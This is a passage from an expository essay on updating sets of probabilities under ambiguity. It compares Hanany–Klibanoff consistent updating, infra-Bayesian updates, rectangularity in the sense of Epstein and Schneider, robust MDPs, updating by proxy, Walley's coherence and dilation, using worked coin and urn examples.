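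Economists knew that one could do this, and many disliked the result. Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, a working version of an article published in 2009, object that the rule lacks *closure*, meaning that an agent can start with preferences of one kind and end up with another. They want closure for two reasons. Economists choose a model because it is tractable and captures certain behaviour, and would like to use it throughout a problem. And if a model's axioms are appealing before an observation, it would be odd for them to lose that appeal afterwards.

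Infra-Bayesians get closure by starting with a larger class of preferences, part of which economists already knew. If every pair has mass 1, an option's value is the minimum, over the distributions, of its expected utility plus a constant that depends on the distribution. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced preferences of this form in 2006 as *variational preferences*. The updated preferences in the coin example are variational. But Hanany and Klibanoff point out that Machina and Schmeidler's rule can also produce preferences outside the variational class. This happens because the distributions usually assign different probabilities to A, so the pairs have different masses after the update. The 2020 work seems to have added the representation by pairs with unequal masses, as well as the theorems that the class is closed under updating and that one can update a prior over several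 sets hypothesis by hypothesis.

### Dropping distributions

In their 2007 article, Hanany and Klibanoff kept closure in the narrower sense, so an agent that starts with a set of probabilities still has one after updating. They describe their rules as the first that are consistent for any event of positive probability and allow Ellsberg's choices. The rules rely on an axiom of dynamic consistency that requires updating to preserve only the agent's chosen plan, not its whole ranking.

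To apply their rules, let f be what the chosen plan pays on A.

1. Find a distribution r in the original set that *supports* the plan. Given A, f must have at least as high an expected utility under r as any feasible f′ that comes with the same payoffs off A.
2. Keep r.
3. Keep as many or as few other distributions as desired, provided that f's expected utility given A is at least as high under each of them as under r, and that the resulting set is closed and convex.
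4. Condition every distribution that remains on A.

This works because r is now the worst case for f. Any alternative f′ does no better than f under r, so its worst case cannot be higher than f's. Hanany and Klibanoff also prove the converse, that every consistent rule that conditions some of the agent's original distributions has this form. They prove too that a supporting distribution always exists if the feasible set is convex, which an agent can ensure by randomising.

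In their narrower urn, red has a probability of 1/3 and blue between 1/4 and 5/12. If yellow loses, the agent plans to bet on red and may keep the distributions in which red is at least as likely as blue. After conditioning, the probability of red ranges from 1/2 to 4/7. If yellow wins, the agent plans to bet on blue and may keep the distributions in which blue is at least as likely as red. The probability of red then ranges from 4/9 to 1/2.

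An agent could update without regard to its plan and still satisfy the axiom in both versions by keeping only the distribution that makes red and blue equally likely. Hanany and Klibanoff show that this rule fails once the agent has a third option, which pays 19/36 on red or blue and leaves the payoff on yellow unchanged. The agent's best plans stay the same, but an agent that thinks red and blue equally likely would now abandon either bet for the third option, since 19/36 is more than 1/2. To stick to its plan, the agent must give red a probability of at least 19/36 if yellow loses and at most 17/36 if yellow wins, and no single distribution does both.

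### The coin with randomisation

The coin example shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose the agent says "tails" on tails and can randomise independently of the environment. Its best plan is to say "heads" on heads with probability x = 1/4. Let w be the weight that a distribution puts on COPY. After heads, the expected reward is

wx + (1 − w)(1 − x).

The expected reward is highest at x = 1 if w is above 1/2, and at x = 0 if w is below 1/2. Only w = 1/2 supports the plan, because every x then gives 1/2. At x = 1/4, the expected reward is 0.75 − 0.5w, which is at least 1/2 exactly when w is at most 1/2. So the agent must keep w = 1/2 and may keep any smaller weights, but must drop every distribution that puts more than half its weight on COPY.

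The table compares the values of four choices of x before the flip with their values after heads. For Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, it uses the largest permitted set, with w from 0 to 1/2.

| Probability of "heads" on heads | Before the flip | Prior-by-prior | Hanany and Klibanoff | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
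| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, the planned choice is still optimal, as their axiom requires, but every x from 0 to 1/2 is now equally good. The agent is willing to carry out its plan but has no reason to prefer it. If it broke the tie by always saying "tails", the whole policy would be worth 0.5 instead of 0.625.

Choosing a different subset would not help. For every x below 1/2, the worst distribution in a set is the one with the most weight on COPY, so the updated value is a straight line in x on that range and cannot peak at x = 1/4. The infra-Bayesian value does peak there, because the constant of 0.5 attached to COPY makes the worst environment change at x = 1/4 instead of x = 1/2.

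Hanany and Klibanoff prove a general version of this. They consider three ways to strengthen their axiom:

- The agent must preserve its ranking of all the feasible plans that share the chosen plan's payoffs off A.
- The chosen plan must remain at least as good as any option it was at least as good as before, including options that were not available.
- If the agent strictly preferred its plan to a feasible alternative with the same payoffs off A, it must still do so after A.

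They show that an agent whose updated preferences come from a set of probabilities on A cannot always satisfy even one of these three conditions. The infra-Bayesian update satisfies all three whenever its scale factor is positive, because it preserves the entire ranking of plans that share g. The constants therefore let the update meet conditions that no choice of subset could always meet.

### What each method needs to know

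To update by Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, the agent must also know what else it could have chosen. Suppose that in COPY, when the coin shows heads, the agent now gets 1/6 instead of 0 for saying "tails" and 1/2 instead of 1 for saying "heads". The other rewards stay the same. The best plan is still to say "tails" on tails and to say "heads" a quarter of the time on heads. Its average reward on heads is still 0.25 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS.

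The plan is the same, but the distribution supporting it now has w = 3/4, so the agent must keep that distribution and may keep any smaller weight. If it kept only weights up to 1/2, as before, then on heads it would value always saying "tails" at about 0.58 and the plan at 0.5, so it would abandon the plan. With the infra-Bayesian update, the agent can use the same constants for both sets of rewards, because what it would have earned on tails has not changed. The planned choice is then worth 0.75, and always saying "tails" is worth 0.67.

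Hanany and Klibanoff prove that updating must depend on the feasible options in this way if it is to produce a set of probabilities. The agent need not remember which of several optimal plans it chose. It can keep only the distributions that would be acceptable under all of those plans, but this can exclude many that it could keep if it knew its plan. In one of their examples with three states, after the agent learns that the third state is false, one optimal plan lets it keep probabilities from 0.125 to 0.6 for the first state, and another lets it keep probabilities from 0.6 to 7/9. An agent that cannot rely on knowing its plan can keep only 0.6.

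Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, give algorithms for finding the supporting distribution from the feasible payoffs, an optimal plan, or both. If a new option appears after the update, the agent may rank it differently using its smaller set than it would have at the start. With the infra-Bayesian update, it would rank the new option correctly as long as g has not changed.

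Some of these methods give results that are easier to misread than others. In the coin example, an agent using Hanany and Klibanoff's rule drops the distributions that favour COPY, even though seeing heads is no evidence against COPY. The smaller set looks like a description of what the agent takes to be possible, but it no longer is one. Pires, defending prior-by-prior updating, similarly argues that a cautious agent would not reject a distribution unless it was sure that it could not be the true one. An infra-Bayesian agent can keep every distribution and record what it would have earned on histories it did not observe as a quantity of utility, which seems less misleading. The resulting object is less familiar, however, and an economist who wants to use standard results about sets of probabilities may reasonably prefer to drop some distributions.

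If the set of distributions is rectangular in Epstein and Schneider's sense, an agent that uses the largest permitted set keeps every distribution, and Hanany and Klibanoff's rule becomes prior-by-prior updating.

### Other attitudes to uncertainty

In their 2008 version, Hanany and Klibanoff extend the method to nearly all continuous, uncertainty-averse preferences, meaning that the agent never ranks a mixture of two equally ranked options below either one. They also cover models based on regret. The argument has the same structure as before. After A, the plan is optimal if some distribution both supports the plan against the feasible alternatives and describes how the agent would trade small amounts of utility between states if it were carrying out the plan.

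One application is the *smooth ambiguity model*, in which the agent need not consider only the worst case. It puts a weight μ(p) on each distribution p, applies an increasing, concave function φ to the expected utility under p, and averages the results. The concavity of φ makes the agent dislike variation across distributions. A Bayesian would update the weight on p by multiplying it by p(A). Under Hanany and Klibanoff's *smooth rule*, the new weight is proportional to

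μ(p) × p(A) × φ′(E_p[plan]) / φ′(E_p[plan|A]),

where φ′ is the slope of φ. The last factor corrects for the difference between what the plan was expected to bring under p as a whole and what it is expected to bring now that A has occurred.

For instance, suppose the urn's sixty uncertain marbles are either 20 blue and 40 yellow or 40 blue and 20 yellow, and the agent gives each possibility a weight of 1/2. With φ(x) = −e^(−x), it plans to bet on red if yellow loses and on blue if yellow wins. After "not yellow", Bayes' rule reduces the weight on the urn with 20 blue marbles to about 0.417, and the agent then bets on blue whether yellow wins or loses. Under the smooth rule, the weight is 0.459 if yellow loses and 0.376 if yellow wins, and the agent makes the planned bet in both cases. The smooth rule keeps both possibilities but gives more weight than Bayes' rule does to the urn in which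 the planned bet looks better. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that this is the only consistent rule within a large class of reweightings of Bayes' rule, and that the order in which information arrives does not affect the result.

Another application is to the *multiplier preferences* of Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent. The agent starts from one reference distribution and considers every other distribution, but adds a penalty that grows with the distance from the reference. For these preferences, a large class of consistent rules leads the agent to update the reference distribution by Bayes' rule. This happens because, with the penalty that Hansen and Sargent use, the agent ranks options as an expected-utility maximiser with a more risk-averse utility function would, so the off-event term cancels. This equivalence also means that the agent cannot have Ellsberg's preferences when each bet pays a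 fixed prize.

More recently, *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* also returned to maximum likelihood. Before observing anything, the agent ranks options by a single benchmark distribution. It considers other plausible distributions only when news arrives, then replaces the benchmark with the one that made the news most likely and conditions it on the news. The model is meant to describe how people depart from Bayes' rule while staying as close to dynamic consistency as possible, so it does not explain how an agent that already plans with a set of probabilities can carry out its plan.

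## When can the rest of the decision tree be ignored?

An agent with a set of probabilities can condition every distribution in the set, forget the other branches and still carry out its plan if the set is *rectangular*. This means that the worst case on one branch does not restrict what the worst case can be on another. The set in the coin example is not rectangular because the same environment, COPY or REVERSE HEADS, governs both sides of the coin.

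### Pasting distributions together

Suppose the agent will learn which of the events A_1, …, A_n has occurred. Take any n + 1 distributions from its set C, with repeats allowed. Use p_0 for the probabilities of the events themselves, and p_i for what follows if A_i occurs. Pasting these together gives

p_0(A_1) × p_1(·|A_1) + … + p_0(A_n) × p_n(·|A_n).

C is rectangular if it contains every distribution of this form. When the agent makes several observations in turn, the condition must hold at every history. For a history h, let C_h contain the members of C conditioned on h, and let N_h contain the probabilities that they give to the next observation. Then C_h must consist of exactly the distributions

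sum over o of m(o) × p_o, for m in N_h and p_o in C_ho,

where ho is h followed by the observation o. This is the definition that Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, gave in more general notation.

With a rectangular set, the agent can compute worst cases one step at a time. Let V_h(f) be the lowest expected utility of f over C_h. Then

V_h(f) = min over m in N_h of the sum over o of m(o) × V_ho(f).

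We can see why by treating the worst case as the choice of an opponent, usually called nature. At h, nature picks the probabilities m for the next observation and a continuation p_o for each possible observation o. Rectangularity lets nature pick each continuation separately, so after each o it picks the one that is worst for f. The value of f under that continuation is V_ho(f), which is also the value that prior-by-prior updating assigns to f after o.

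Dynamic consistency follows if every distribution in the set gives every possible observation positive probability. Suppose plans f and f′ differ only after observation o, where f has the higher worst case. Switching from f′ to f raises one term of the sum for every m and leaves the others unchanged, so it raises the minimum. The payoffs on the other branches can change which m is worst, and therefore how far apart the two plans are, but not which plan is better. The infra-Bayesian update then ranks the agent's options just as prior-by-prior updating does, and the agent doesn't need the constants.

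Epstein and Schneider also prove the converse. If an agent uses the maximin rule at every history and considers only what can still happen, it is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates prior by prior. This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because the result requires consistency only for the observations in a fixed information structure. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, give a similar condition for agents that average over distributions instead of taking the worst one.

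### The coin with a larger set

Every set has a *rectangular hull*, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. In the coin example, the hull allows either environment to apply on either branch, which adds two environments and their mixtures. If COPY applies on tails and REVERSE HEADS on heads, the agent gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads" on both branches. If REVERSE HEADS applies on tails and COPY on heads, the agent gets 0.5 on tails whatever it says, and on heads it gets 1 for "heads" and 0 for "tails".

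| Answer on tails | Answer on heads | COPY on tails, REVERSE HEADS on heads | REVERSE HEADS on tails, COPY on heads | Worst case, original set | Worst case, hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee from always saying "tails" falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the agent no longer prefers this to saying "heads" after seeing heads. The agent is indifferent between the two answers once it sees heads, as a conditioning agent always was, but it is now indifferent before the flip too.

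Randomising recovers part of the loss. If the agent says "heads" with probability x on the heads branch, its worst case there is the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is highest at 0.5, when x = 1/2. On the tails branch, it can guarantee 0.5 by saying "tails". Its best guarantee is therefore 0.5, compared with 0.625 under the original set.

With the 0.1 bonus for saying "heads" on heads, always saying "tails" is worth 0.25 under the hull, while saying "tails" on tails and "heads" on heads is worth 0.3. The agent therefore plans from the start to say "heads" on heads, and it does. An agent that keeps the original set and conditions prior by prior also says "heads" on heads, but departs from its plan in doing so. Enlarging the set removes this inconsistency by changing the plan, while the behaviour stays the same.

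A guarantee over the hull also holds over the original set, so the agent never overestimates what it is guaranteed. But the hull represents a different belief, because it allows for a rule that switches with the coin, while the agent in the example knows that the rule stays the same.

### Is the enlargement harmless?

Epstein and Schneider reply that we should distinguish the distributions an agent thinks possible from the set of distributions that represents its preferences. Only the set representing preferences reflects the agent's reasoning, including its use of backward induction. On this reading, that set can include pasted distributions that the agent doesn't think possible.

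In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021) describe a government advised by a panel of experts, each with their own probability distribution. The government follows the most pessimistic expert. To keep the advice from changing once some information arrives, it adds imaginary experts whose opinions combine parts of the real experts' opinions. They prove that the hull is the largest set that adds no new opinion about what the panel will learn or about what would follow from learning it.

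Each part of a pasted opinion is therefore respectable, but the whole can contradict something that every expert knows. Both papers use a version of Ellsberg's urn in which red has a probability of 1/3 and blue a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. Suppose someone will announce whether the marble is yellow. One expert thinks that blue has a probability of 1/2, so the chance of "not yellow" is 5/6. Another thinks that blue has a probability of 1/6, so a marble that is not yellow has a 2/3 chance of being red. Pasting the two opinions gives red a probability of 5/9, as if the urn held fifty red marbles, when everyone knows that it holds thirty. If yellow also wins, the bets have these worst-case values:

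| | Red or yellow | Blue or yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Original set, before the announcement | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Original set, after "not yellow" | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| Hull, before the announcement | 1/2 | 4/9 |

With the hull, the agent prefers red throughout. It is therefore consistent, but it no longer has the preference for "blue or yellow" that the example was meant to capture. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this loss and conclude that uncertainty makes dynamic consistency problematic in some settings.

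They think the condition is natural when people describe the world one step at a time. In their simplest case, a quantity goes up or down by one at each step, and the agent knows only that the probability of going up lies in some range, say from 0.4 to 0.6. The rectangular set allows any probability in that range at each step, whatever came before.

Using the rectangular set differs from believing in a fixed but unknown probability. Consider a bet that the first two steps go the same way. Under the rectangular set it is worth 0.4, because after either first step, the probability of a repeat can be as low as the range permits. With a fixed probability p, the bet wins with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 0.5. Like the environment in the coin example, a fixed unknown probability would be a *hidden state variable*, something unobserved that affects every step. Epstein and Schneider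 remark that their model can be read as leaving such variables out.

Part of Epstein and Schneider's case is that the alternative looks odd. In Hansen and Sargent's robust control model, an agent starts with every distribution within a certain distance of a reference distribution. This set is not rectangular, and how the agent updates it depends on the agent's plan. Epstein and Schneider describe two situations in which a consumer reaches the same point with the same wealth and faces the same prices from then on. The situations differ in what prices would have been on a branch that did not occur, and this difference changes how the robust control consumer spends. An infra-Bayesian agent's choices can also depend on what would have happened on such a branch.

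### The order of observations

Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the agent will learn, and when. The urn set above is rectangular if someone announces whether the marble is red, because every distribution in the set gives red the same probability, but not if someone announces whether the marble is yellow. Likewise, the original set in the coin example, with mixtures included, would be rectangular if the agent learned the environment before it saw the coin.

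This matters when the agent can decide what to observe. Suppose it may answer before looking at the coin. Its original set is then already rectangular, because it learns nothing before it acts, and always saying "tails" is worth 0.5. If it looks first and enlarges its set to make it rectangular, always saying "tails" is worth 0.25. An agent that adjusts its set this way for each order of observations would give up some of its payoff to avoid seeing the coin. Epstein and Schneider's theory avoids this problem by taking the information structure as given. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) object in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy* that a theory that restricts what people may learn cannot analyse problems in which they choose or influence their information.

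The set of distributions that an agent's evidence allows also need not be rectangular. Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information*, therefore separate this set, the objective information, from the subjective set the agent uses to make decisions. Dynamic consistency requires the subjective set to be rectangular, so it may have to include distributions that the evidence rules out.

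Their proof for the urn takes two distributions that give blue different probabilities, b and b′, and pastes the first one's probability of "not yellow" onto the second one's probabilities given "not yellow". Red then has a probability of (1/3) × (1/3 + b)/(1/3 + b′), which differs from 1/3. A rectangular set consistent with the evidence can therefore contain only one distribution, which makes the agent an ordinary Bayesian. Similarly, in the coin example, pasting two different weights on COPY makes the weight depend on the coin, so an agent that stays consistent with the evidence must use a single weight.

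Riedel and colleagues prefer to let the agent include distributions that the evidence excludes, which they call *overselection*. They limit it with two further axioms. First, if the evidence allows only one distribution, the agent uses it. Second, if the next observation determines the outcomes of two options, and one option is at least as good as the other under every distribution the evidence allows, the agent ranks it at least as high. Together with dynamic consistency, these axioms keep the agent's subjective set inside the rectangular hull of the evidence, though the set can be smaller than the hull.

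They also warn against always using the whole hull, because different bodies of evidence can have the same hull. For example, knowing that a single environment governs both sides of the coin is more informative than knowing that either environment may govern either side, but both give the same hull. An agent that always used the hull could not use this extra information. Riedel and colleagues regard overselection as a mark of sophistication in someone who foresees a conflict, but the agent still guards against cases that it has evidence to rule out.

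### Robust planning

Researchers who compute policies for machines face the same choice. In a *Markov decision process*, the agent sees the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action. In a robust version, the agent knows only that these probabilities lie in an uncertainty set, and it looks for the policy that does best in the worst case.

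The usual assumption is *(s,a)-rectangularity*, under which each pair of a state s and an action a has its own set U(s,a), and nature chooses from each independently. If R(s,a) is the reward and γ is a discount factor below 1, the value of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over a of min over θ in U(s,a) of { R(s,a) + γ × expected V(next state) under θ }.

The agent can start from any guess at V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ, so the values converge.

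A weaker assumption, *s-rectangularity*, keeps nature's choices independent across states but lets the choices for different actions in the same state depend on one another. The coin example shows the difference if we treat the reward as part of the next state. Under s-rectangularity, nature picks one environment for both answers after heads, so the agent can hedge by randomising, and its best guarantee is 0.5. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, nature can choose REVERSE HEADS if the agent answers "heads" and COPY if it answers "tails". Both answers are then worth 0, so randomising does not help, and the best guarantee is 0.25. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) cites this excess of caution as the reason researchers have proposed weaker assumptions.

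Correlation across states breaks the recursion. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives an example in which one unknown number fixes transition probabilities in two different states. The worst case can no longer be chosen separately for each state, so the agent can guarantee itself more, but the guarantee is harder to compute. With no assumption on the uncertainty set, even approximating the value of a given policy is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states that the error-shrinking step described above does not exist for non-rectangular sets.

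*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a counterpart to Epstein and Schneider's theorem. It finds that the rectangular uncertainty sets are exactly those that allow a recursion of this kind for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor. They are also exactly the sets that always have a *stationary* policy (one that depends only on the current state) that is optimal wherever the agent starts.

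### Supra-MDPs

*Crisp supra decision processes*, the fourth part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, defines a *crisp supra-MDP* as a Markov decision process in which each state and action lead to a credal set of distributions over the next state. In its example, conservationists decide each year whether to protect a tiger population from poachers. The population dies out that year with probability 0.06 if they protect it, and with a probability between 0.08 and 0.2 if they do nothing, depending on how well connected the tigers' habitats are.

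Nature's strategy, called a *copolicy*, picks a distribution from the relevant credal set after each history and action. It may pick differently every time, so the set of environments is (s,a)-rectangular. Backward induction therefore works. If L(s,a) is the loss from taking action a in state s, the lowest worst-case loss from step n onwards, without discounting, is

C(s,n) = min over a of { L(s,a) + max over θ in T(s,a) of expected C(next state, n + 1) under θ },

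where T(s,a) is the credal set. (The formula printed in the post omits L(s,a), which has to be there if the agent is minimising its total loss.) Working back from the last step gives an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the time. For an infinite horizon with discounting and finitely many states and actions, the post proves that a stationary optimal policy exists.

In the tiger example, the independence assumption may be false without changing the worst case. Habitats that are poorly connected this year will probably be poorly connected next year, so the extinction probabilities are correlated. But the highest extinction probability is the worst one every year. If the conservationists do nothing for ten years, the population's worst-case chance of survival is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, whether the probability is fixed or varies from year to year. The coin example is different because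 the environment that is worst for "tails" on heads is not the one that is worst for "tails" on tails.

The post also shows how to simplify an ordinary Markov decision process that is too large to solve, by merging states and using a credal set to cover the differences between them. Any loss bound for the simplified problem holds for the full one, but it may be loose because merging discards whatever the agent knew about how the merged states are related.

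Not every infra-Bayesian hypothesis has this form. The post proves that any law generated by a set of ordinary environments can be written as a *supra-POMDP*, in which the agent sees only part of the state. The hidden part can record which environment the agent is in, which preserves the correlation between branches. In the coin example, it would record whether the agent is in COPY or REVERSE HEADS. But the agent cannot observe the hidden part, so it cannot use the recursion above to choose an action for each state.

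### Caring about the order of events

Gul and Pesendorfer keep consequentialism and backward induction without restricting what the agent may learn. To do this they give up reduction, as Wang did, so the agent can care about the order in which uncertainty resolves. Suppose an urn holds blue and green balls in unknown proportions, and the agent wins if a ball drawn from it is blue and a fair coin lands heads, or if the ball is green and the coin lands tails. If the agent sees the ball first, it then faces a fair coin toss whatever the colour, so the prospect is as good as a bet on a fair coin. If it sees the coin first, it is left with a bet on the ball's colour, which it values less if it dislikes unknown odds.

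The rule called *updating by proxy* starts from a capacity, which gives each event its lowest probability, and breaks it into weights on groups of states. In Ellsberg's original urn, red alone has a weight of 1/3, and blue and yellow share a weight of 2/3. If someone is to announce whether the marble is yellow, the agent divides the shared weight between the two announcements in proportion to how many of the states sharing it are consistent with each. Blue and yellow get 1/3 each, so after "not yellow" the agent gives red and blue a probability of 1/2 each. To value a plan in advance, the agent works out what the plan will be worth after each announcement, then evaluates those values with the original capacity.

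| Bet | No announcement | Announcement of whether the marble is yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Red, yellow loses | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Blue, yellow loses | 0 | 1/6 |
| Red, yellow wins | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Blue, yellow wins | 2/3 | 1/2 |

This agent never departs from a plan and never wants to commit itself in advance. But it has Ellsberg's preferences only when there is no announcement, and if yellow is a winning color, it would pay to avoid hearing an announcement.

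Gul and Pesendorfer derive the rule from four conditions. The distinctive one is that not all news can be bad news, which means that if a prospect will be worth at most c whatever the agent learns, it must be worth at most c now. Prior-by-prior updating and the Dempster–Shafer rule both violate this. Another condition treats all states alike, which makes the rule depend on how one describes the problem. If half the labels in the urn said "light blue" and "dark blue" instead of "blue", so that blue became two states, blue's share of the 2/3 would rise from 1/3 to 4/9. After "not yellow", the agent would then strictly prefer blue to red. Gul and Pesendorfer note that one can drop this condition and weight the states unequally, but then the rule is no longer unique.

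The rule covers only sets that are the core of a special kind of convex capacity. It does not apply to the original coin example, because the set of mixtures of COPY and REVERSE HEADS is not the core of any convex capacity. It does apply to the hull. Every prior in the hull gives heads a probability of 1/2, so there is no weight to divide between the two sides of the coin, and updating by proxy gives the same result as conditioning prior by prior. Always saying "tails" is again worth 0.25, and the agent is again indifferent after heads.

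## What follows if one conditions every probability and accepts the inconsistency?

Conditioning each distribution separately is still the standard way to update a set of probabilities. Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025) list it in *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* among the rules that machine learning researchers now apply to such sets. Its defenders derive it from requirements weaker than full dynamic consistency. An agent that follows the rule will sometimes abandon its plan, and if it foresees this, it may pay to avoid free information.

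### Called-off bets

Peter Walley calls prior-by-prior updating the generalised Bayes rule, and its justification concerns the prices at which an agent would buy a gamble. Suppose the agent can buy a gamble f at price y and gets its money back if A does not occur. Under a distribution p, this called-off bet is worth p(A)(E_p[f|A] − y). If every distribution in the set gives A positive probability, the highest price at which none of them gives the bet a negative value is the lowest conditional expectation of f given A. Under the generalised Bayes rule, this is also the most the agent would pay for f after observing A. If its limit were higher after the observation, it would make purchases it had refused as called-off bets, and if its limit were lower, it would turn down purchases it had accepted.

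Walley's general requirement is *coherence*. The basic idea, as Bradley explains in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022), is to avoid a sure loss, both at any one time and in moving from old attitudes to new ones. Pires describes Walley's theory as treating conditional prices as no less basic than unconditional ones and adding a condition that links the two. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014), Grünwald and Halpern report Walley's result that conditioning is, in a sense, the only coherent way to update.

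In a called-off bet, the agent chooses between buying f and doing nothing, and either way it gets nothing if A fails. That payoff is therefore the same under every distribution and drops out of the comparison. So the requirement is one instance of dynamic consistency, for an agent that has nothing at stake if A fails. It does not cover an agent that would make another purchase if A failed.

Walley also compares options differently. Maximin compares the worst case of one policy with the worst case of another, even if these come from different distributions. Under Walley's ordering, as Grünwald and Halpern describe it, one policy is at least as good as another only if it does at least as well under every distribution. This compares the policies under one distribution at a time, so the off-history payoff cancels, as it does for a single probability. An agent with this ordering can therefore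 condition every distribution and keep its earlier ranking of plans. The impossibility theorems assume a complete ranking, so they do not apply to this ordering, which leaves many pairs of options unranked. The agent needs a further rule to choose between unranked options.

### What Pires assumes

Pires keeps maximin and a complete ranking. She assumes that the agent's ranking after each event satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, that it ignores payoffs outside the event, and that learning something does not change the agent's tastes for lotteries with known odds. Her axiom about options worth the same as a sure payoff is the only link between choices before and after the observation.

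That axiom is also a limited form of dynamic consistency. It applies only to comparisons between an option and a sure payoff, when the agent would get that same payoff if A did not occur. Requiring consistency for every pair of options, whatever the agent would get if A did not occur, would have ruled out the preferences Pires wanted to model, because she had already assumed consequentialism. She interprets her axiom as coherence in the agent's pessimism, meaning that the agent weighs the states in A against one another the same way before and after learning A.

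If some distributions gave A zero probability, the updated set must include all the conditioned distributions but may include others. The agent's earlier preferences then do not determine its later ones.

### A fair coin with unknown odds

Let X be the event that a fair coin lands heads. Let Y be an event, independent of the coin, whose probability q could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who knows the outcomes tells the agent whether X and Y agree, meaning that both occurred or neither did. The probability of "agree" is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2, whatever q is. Conditioning gives

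P(X | agree) = (q/2)/(1/2) = q, and P(X | disagree) = ((1 − q)/2)/(1/2) = 1 − q.

As q ranges from 0 to 1, so does the probability of heads given each answer. The agent gave heads a probability of exactly 1/2 before hearing the answer, but after hearing either one it can say only that the probability lies between 0 and 1.

This is called *dilation*. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) describes it as a uniform loss of precision. According to Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld's 1993 study was the first systematic one. Dilation doesn't require total ignorance about Y. If q lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the probability of heads goes from 1/2 to that same range after either answer.

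### Paying to stay uninformed

Before the agent hears the answer, a bet that costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the coin lands heads has an expected gain of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. After "agree", the worst case is q = 0, in which the agent loses 0.4, so a maximin agent refuses the bet. After "disagree", the worst case is q = 1, and it also refuses. An agent that foresees this expects to gain nothing if it hears the answer and 0.1 if it doesn't, so it would pay up to 0.1 to avoid hearing the answer.

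I. J. Good's theorem of 1967 shows that free information never lowers an ordinary Bayesian's expected utility. With a single distribution P, the best the agent can do without the information is the maximum over choices f of the sum of P(o)E[f|o], where o ranges over the possible observations. With the information, it can choose a different f after each o, which cannot do worse because it could still choose the same f every time. The proof assumes that the choices that look best after each observation together form the best plan, which may not be true with a set of distributions.

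The four policies show what goes wrong:

| After "agree" | After "disagree" | Expected gain | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Accept | Refuse | 0.5q − 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Refuse | Accept | 0.3 − 0.5q | −0.2 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 0 | 0 |

If the agent would accept after "disagree", it should accept after "agree", because accepting gives 0.1 and refusing gives −0.2. If it would refuse after "disagree", it should refuse after "agree", because refusing gives 0 and accepting gives −0.2. The right choice after "agree" depends on what the agent would do after "disagree", as in the coin example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS.

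If the agent can randomise and would accept with probability d after "disagree", it does best to accept with the same probability after "agree", which guarantees it 0.1d. Any probability of accepting after "agree" can therefore be right, depending on what the agent would have done after "disagree".

The conditioning agent refuses after both answers, and each refusal is the best response to the other. It would have to change both choices together to gain the 0.1. If an agent instead updates using the off-history part of its optimal policy, it accepts after either answer, so the answer neither helps nor harms it. More generally, free information cannot reduce what such an agent can guarantee itself, because the agent can always choose a policy that ignores the information.

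The two middle rows of the table are called-off bets. The agent refuses each bet because it could lose 0.2 on average, but together the bets gain 0.1 whatever q is. Refusing both is still coherent, since an agent that does so loses nothing.

Walley's ordering doesn't prevent it either. After "agree", accepting is better than refusing if q is above 0.4 and worse if q is below 0.4, so the ordering leaves the two unranked and the agent may do either. The same is true after "disagree". But if the agent refuses both times, its policy is worse under every distribution than accepting both times. An agent can therefore make only permissible choices and still end up with a policy that it ranks below another. Adam Elga has used a related case to argue against imprecise probabilities. Pedersen and Wheeler object that a series of choices is not equivalent to one choice of a whole plan.

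### When does the adversary choose?

Grünwald and Halpern explain the inconsistency by treating the problem as a game against a bookie, who chooses a distribution from the set and wants the agent to lose. In one version, the bookie chooses before the observation, and the agent's equilibrium strategy is its optimal plan. In the other, the bookie also sees the observation before choosing, and the agent's equilibrium strategy is to condition every distribution and apply maximin. If the set has only one member, the bookie has no choice to make, so the two games are the same.

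On this account, an agent is inconsistent only if it plans for one game and then acts as if it were playing the other. This also explains why information can hurt the agent. When the bookie can wait, the observation may help him more.

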